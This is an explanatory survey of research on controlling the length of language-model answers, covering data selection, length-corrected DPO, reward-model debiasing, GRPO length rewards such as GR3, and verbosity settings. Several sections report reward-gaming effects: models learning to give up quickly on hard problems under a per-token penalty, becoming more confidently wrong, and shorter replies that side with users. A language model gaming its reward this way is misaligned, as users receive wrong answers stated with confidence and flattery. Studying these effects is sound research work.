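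Training examples meant to improve reasoning can also make ordinary chat answers ramble. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral trained a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The developers tried adding long chains of thought to the training examples for the ordinary chat versions. The more they added, the better the models did on science and maths benchmarks, but the answers also contained more reflection, internal monologue and backtracking. One solution opened with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step" and broke off twice with "Wait". The developers considered this style unnatural for a general chat model.

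Ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest Ministral reasoning model very wordy and repetitive, and some of its outputs never ended. The developers then trained it to match a stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the example text alone. This reduced the verbosity and made later reinforcement learning more stable.

### Selecting concise training data

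If models copy the length of their training examples, selecting concise examples should shorten their answers. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI tested this with its own data-selection method on models that answer questions about images. Its 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284. Average accuracy over 20 benchmarks was 69.1% for DatologyAI's model and 70.4% for Qwen's.

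That forty-fold gap exaggerates the effect of data selection, because Qwen's model writes out its reasoning. A fairer comparison is with a model of the same size trained on the unselected data, which was 14.2 percentage points less accurate than DatologyAI's model and used 2.3 times as much computation per correct answer. The researchers estimate computation as proportional to answer length, so these figures imply that data selection shortened answers by a little less than half, as well as making them more accurate.

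Some of Qwen's extra text was useful. Among models with 2 billion parameters, the one that wrote out its reasoning beat the concise one on four of eight groups of abilities, but with 4 billion, it did so on only one. Even at that size, each model correctly answered some questions that the other got wrong. Training on concise data is therefore a good way to reduce padding, but it can't fully replace written reasoning.

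### Preference pairs

Data selection has less effect if later preference training rewards longer answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can include a correction for length. In each pair of answers, let $y_w$ be the preferred one and $y_l$ the other, with $P$ the model in training and $P_0$ its starting version. DPO computes

$$D = \beta\log\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

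and minimises $-\log\sigma(D)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training thus makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The strength of the push from each pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(D)$, so it weakens as $D$ grows.

Now suppose that the raters' preferences follow a reward $r$, but the developer wants a model that maximises $r - \alpha|y|$, with a charge of $\alpha$ for every token. By the same reasoning as for typicality bias, the best model satisfies

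$$P(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the formula for preferences changes the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(D + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets. At the start of training, when $D = 0$, this reduces the strength of the push from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the strength rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and more from pairs in which the shorter one was.

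*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Park and colleagues (2024) added a length term to DPO. Another method, SimPO, uses length normalisation, much as translation researchers did in beam search.

Developers can also use preference training to discourage endless generation. In preference training for Ministral 3, the model wrote two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranked them. Any answer that fell into an endless loop automatically counted as the worse one. *Ministral 3* describes training on outputs the model generates during training as particularly important for removing endless generation. A fixed set of well-written answers would contain no such loops to penalise.

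### Correcting the reward model

When a reward model supplies the preferences, developers can first try to remove its length bias. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Singhal and colleagues found this correction unreliable.

To measure how the bias varies with length, Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model in the usual way, then trained a small network $f$ to predict its scores from length alone. In the reward model they examined, scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

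They then continued training the reward model with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r, f(|y|)\big)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the small network's predictions. The first term teaches the model to rank answers as people do, and the second penalises any scores that length alone could predict. The small network and the reward model took turns training, so that the network could keep up with changes in the bias.

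The table compares this with two earlier corrections, using Qwen2.5-7B. ODIN gives a reward model separate outputs for quality and length. The first two columns show the reward models' accuracy on human preferences. To test the effect on answers, the researchers had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's, corrected for length.

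| Correction | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | Tokens per answer after DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Charge per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

Using the fitted curve shortened answers by almost a third and raised the win rate. The reward model's overall accuracy on human preferences barely changed, at 69.8% compared with 70.1%, but the model became less accurate when the longer answer was better. Zhao and colleagues regard most of that loss as the removal of a shortcut, but accept that people may sometimes have good reason to prefer more detail.

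### Newer reward models can penalise length

A correction that assumes a bias towards long answers could make some newer reward models worse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171) and a wordy version of the same right answer (477). A reward model without length bias should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or wordy.

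All five showed some length bias, but in different directions. The oldest, based on a network called DeBERTa, could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they were similar in length, but often chose the right answer when it was the wordy one. Several newer models chose a short wrong answer over a wordy right one more often than they should have. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

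Fein and colleagues removed the bias from inside the network. They collected the activation vectors that the reward model produced for wordy right answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. For each new answer with activation vector $h$, the model then computes its score from

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

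which is the same vector with its component along $p$ removed. This needs no retraining, and developers don't have to know beforehand whether the model favours long answers or short ones.

The correction narrowed the gaps on the maths problems in both directions. On a separate preference benchmark, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the newer models it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as the correction restored some reward for long answers. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

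Fein and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts. They built new probes for this from other chat prompts, because the maths probes might not have transferred. The average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-corrected win rate of the chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models. They did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so their results do not show that doing so would make a model more concise.

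### Length in the reinforcement-learning reward

Correcting a reward model doesn't help when the reward comes from checking a maths answer or running a program. Developers can then change the reward itself. Li, Lou and colleagues compare the main formulas for this in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026). In the table, $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the group of responses to the same prompt, and $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of those lengths.

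| Type | New reward |
|---|---|
| Charge per token | $R - \lambda\ell$ |
| Penalty near a limit | $R$ up to length $a$, then falling in a straight line to $R - \lambda$ at the limit $b$ |
| Charge on right answers only | $R - \lambda\,\sigma\big((\ell-\bar\ell)/s_\ell\big)$ if $R = 1$, otherwise $R$ |
| GR3 | $R \,/\, (1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell)$ |

A fixed penalty per token can favour answers that are too short. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.001. A correct solution of 1,200 tokens then scores −0.2, which is lower than the −0.01 scored by a wrong guess of 10 tokens.

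Lowering the charge doesn't fully solve this under GRPO, which judges each response against others in its group. With the charge included, a response's advantage (the number that determines how strongly training encourages it) is

$$\hat A = \frac{(R-\bar R) - \lambda(\ell-\bar\ell)}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the new rewards in the group. On a problem that the model always gets wrong, every $R$ is the same, so $s = \lambda s_\ell$ and

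$$\hat A = -\frac{\ell-\bar\ell}{s_\ell}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ has cancelled out, so three wrong responses of 10, 500 and 990 tokens have advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, however small the penalty is. The model therefore learns to give up quickly on hard problems. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a per-token penalty quickly shortened responses and severely reduced their quality at every strength they tried.

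A fixed length limit avoids penalising short answers but ignores problem difficulty. After 800 training steps, a version with a 4,000-token limit solved 32.5% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. Penalising length only in correct answers removes the incentive to give up, but this works only if the reward depends solely on whether the answer is right or wrong. It can also favour shallow work on easier problems. One such version scored 60.5% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% for GRPO.

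GR3, short for group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. The researchers used $\alpha = 0.33$, which gives a right answer a reward of 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length, and 0.60 at twice that length. The average comes from the current group, so the model can write more without lowering its reward on a hard problem where all its responses are long.

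The method also works with graded rewards, such as a reward model's, and its formula limits how much quality the model can give up for brevity and still earn a higher reward. An answer of almost no length earns at most its original reward, so it can't beat a full-marks answer of average length unless that original reward is above 0.75.

To choose $\alpha$, Li and colleagues required that a top-scoring response of average length should still earn at least the group's average reward:

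$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \bar R_{\text{new}}.$$

Otherwise training would discourage some of the model's best responses. They used a short initial trial to pick the largest $\alpha$ that almost always met this condition. They also left out groups in which every response got full marks, because the condition can fail in those groups.

They then trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off, on real chat prompts, using scores from a reward model. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding user requests. The table also gives the average number of tokens per answer.

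| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of both models' answers. With GR3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly more on Arena-Hard while its answers stayed almost the same length. GRPO alone reached 90.6, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. But about half the text in the GRPO model's answers was evidently not needed for that score.

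The reward model in this experiment was one of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues had tested. Its scores still rose with length on their general benchmark, and that was apparently enough to double the length of chat answers in GRPO training. A reward model that penalises wordy maths solutions can therefore still push a chat model towards longer answers.

GR3 also shortened reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 52.4% of AIME 2024 problems before further training, using 13,213 tokens on average. GRPO raised this to 57.1% with 11,079 tokens, and GR3 to 60.1% with 7,923. On a coding benchmark, GR3 used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO but scored slightly lower (41.6 compared with 42.4). A much stronger penalty, with $\alpha = 1$, made responses far shorter but lost much of the improvement.

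### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A model that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may learn to raise it in another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO with a penalty per token and repeated each run from four random starting points. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%.

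The model also got more answers wrong, even as its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

A plausible reason is that reward models score hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with an expression of uncertainty. A phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" lowers the reward and adds tokens, so a length penalty discourages it further. This doesn't explain why the model got more facts wrong. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

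Lamparth and colleagues argue that the usual tests can't detect such a substitution. Let $\phi$ be a feature of an answer such as its length. A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on $\phi$ in a fixed set of answers, then subtracts that part:

$$R'(y) = R(y) - g\,\phi(y).$$

The researchers chose $g$ so that the new reward no longer depends on $\phi$ in that set. But training moves the model towards answers unlike those in the set. For these new answers, the same $g$ may correct too much or too little, and other biases may matter more.

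They proved more generally that no score computed only from the fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or made answers worse, even if the score uses the real quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test answers the same and shows that changing only the starting model can change the outcome.

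A correction for length bias published by Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But within single prompts, which matter when choosing among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models ended up with a bias towards shorter answers, and for three of them this was larger than the original bias.

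Shorter replies can also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people who described a dispute in which other readers had judged them at fault. Replies that sided with the user were on average about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Rewarding brevity might therefore encourage a model to agree with the user, although the length penalty in the GRPO experiment did not significantly change flattery.

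This is a serious objection to judging a correction only by length and a preference score. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found too little reported about any of them to rule out substitution. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the resulting answers, and repeating this with at least two different starting models.

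The experiment used a small model and a plain per-token penalty, which GR3 was designed to avoid, so it does not show that every length correction has this effect. But the main evidence for GR3 in chat is its scores on two benchmarks, which could easily miss a rise in unfounded confidence. Testing GR3's chat models on factual questions would be a simple way to check for this.

### Asking for a short answer

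Length-aware training changes the usual length of a model's answers, but the right length depends on the reader. A user who wants a short answer can ask for one, if the model has learned to follow such requests.

Developers can train this directly. Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a length limit into the prompts of preference pairs, so that an answer over the limit loses to one within it. Reinforcement learning can do the same by rewarding closeness to a target length $\ell_T$:

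$$R - \lambda\,|\ell-\ell_T|.$$

L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) uses a reward term of this kind, with a target length. Unlike a per-token penalty, the term does not reward outputs for being shorter than the target. If the prompt states a target that varies during training, the model can learn to match the stated length.

Requests for brevity work on current models, though how well depends on the model. In the tests of MinimalLM, an instruction to stay within about 200 words cut token use by 45% on its own. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested the popular trick of asking models to write in clipped, telegram-like language, using eight models and five sets of mostly multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The mildest version of the instruction reduced the average cost per question by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4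 was cheaper on only two of the five sets, because most of its billed output was hidden reasoning, which the instruction didn't shorten.

Users would normally see smaller savings than these. The comparison answers came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences, so they were probably longer than the models' usual ones. The clipped answers were also capped at 300 tokens instead of 400. For many questions, a single letter or word was a complete answer, and the savings were smaller on maths problems that needed several steps.

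Shortening a question can make the answer longer if the question becomes less clear. Adeyemi and colleagues deleted articles, prepositions and similar words from prompts, which made each question about 15 tokens shorter. GPT-5.4's responses grew by 18 tokens on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 13 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 10, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Because output tokens cost more than input tokens, the total cost rose for all of these models except GPT-4o. Accuracy collapsed when still more words were deleted.

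### OpenAI's verbosity setting

OpenAI offers developers a setting called verbosity, with the values low, medium and high. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says it sets "a general token range at the system prompt level", and that developers and users can still steer the length within that range by prompting. The system prompt contains the standing instructions for a conversation, so the setting seems to work more like an instruction than a token cap. For code, low verbosity gives shorter programs with little commentary, while medium and high give more structured code with explanations.

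OpenAI has also been making its models' usual answers shorter. OpenAI's (2025) guide describes GPT-5.2 as generally less verbose than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, though still sensitive to the prompt. The company describes GPT-5.5's default style as more concise and direct. The default verbosity setting is still medium, but OpenAI recommends low as a starting point for developers who want concise responses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own products, and fewer output tokens could mean less hidden reasoning as well as shorter answers.

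Instructions written for one model can therefore be unnecessary for a later one. In its guide to the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI notes that Astra tends to write more concisely by default and advises developers moving to it to revisit instructions like "be concise". *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reported the advice on 18 November 2026. The risk is probably that an instruction meant to restrain a wordy model will make a concise one leave out something the reader needs. OpenAI had already warned in its guide to GPT-5.5 that customer-facing products may need explicit instructions to add warmth and explain the reasons for an answer.
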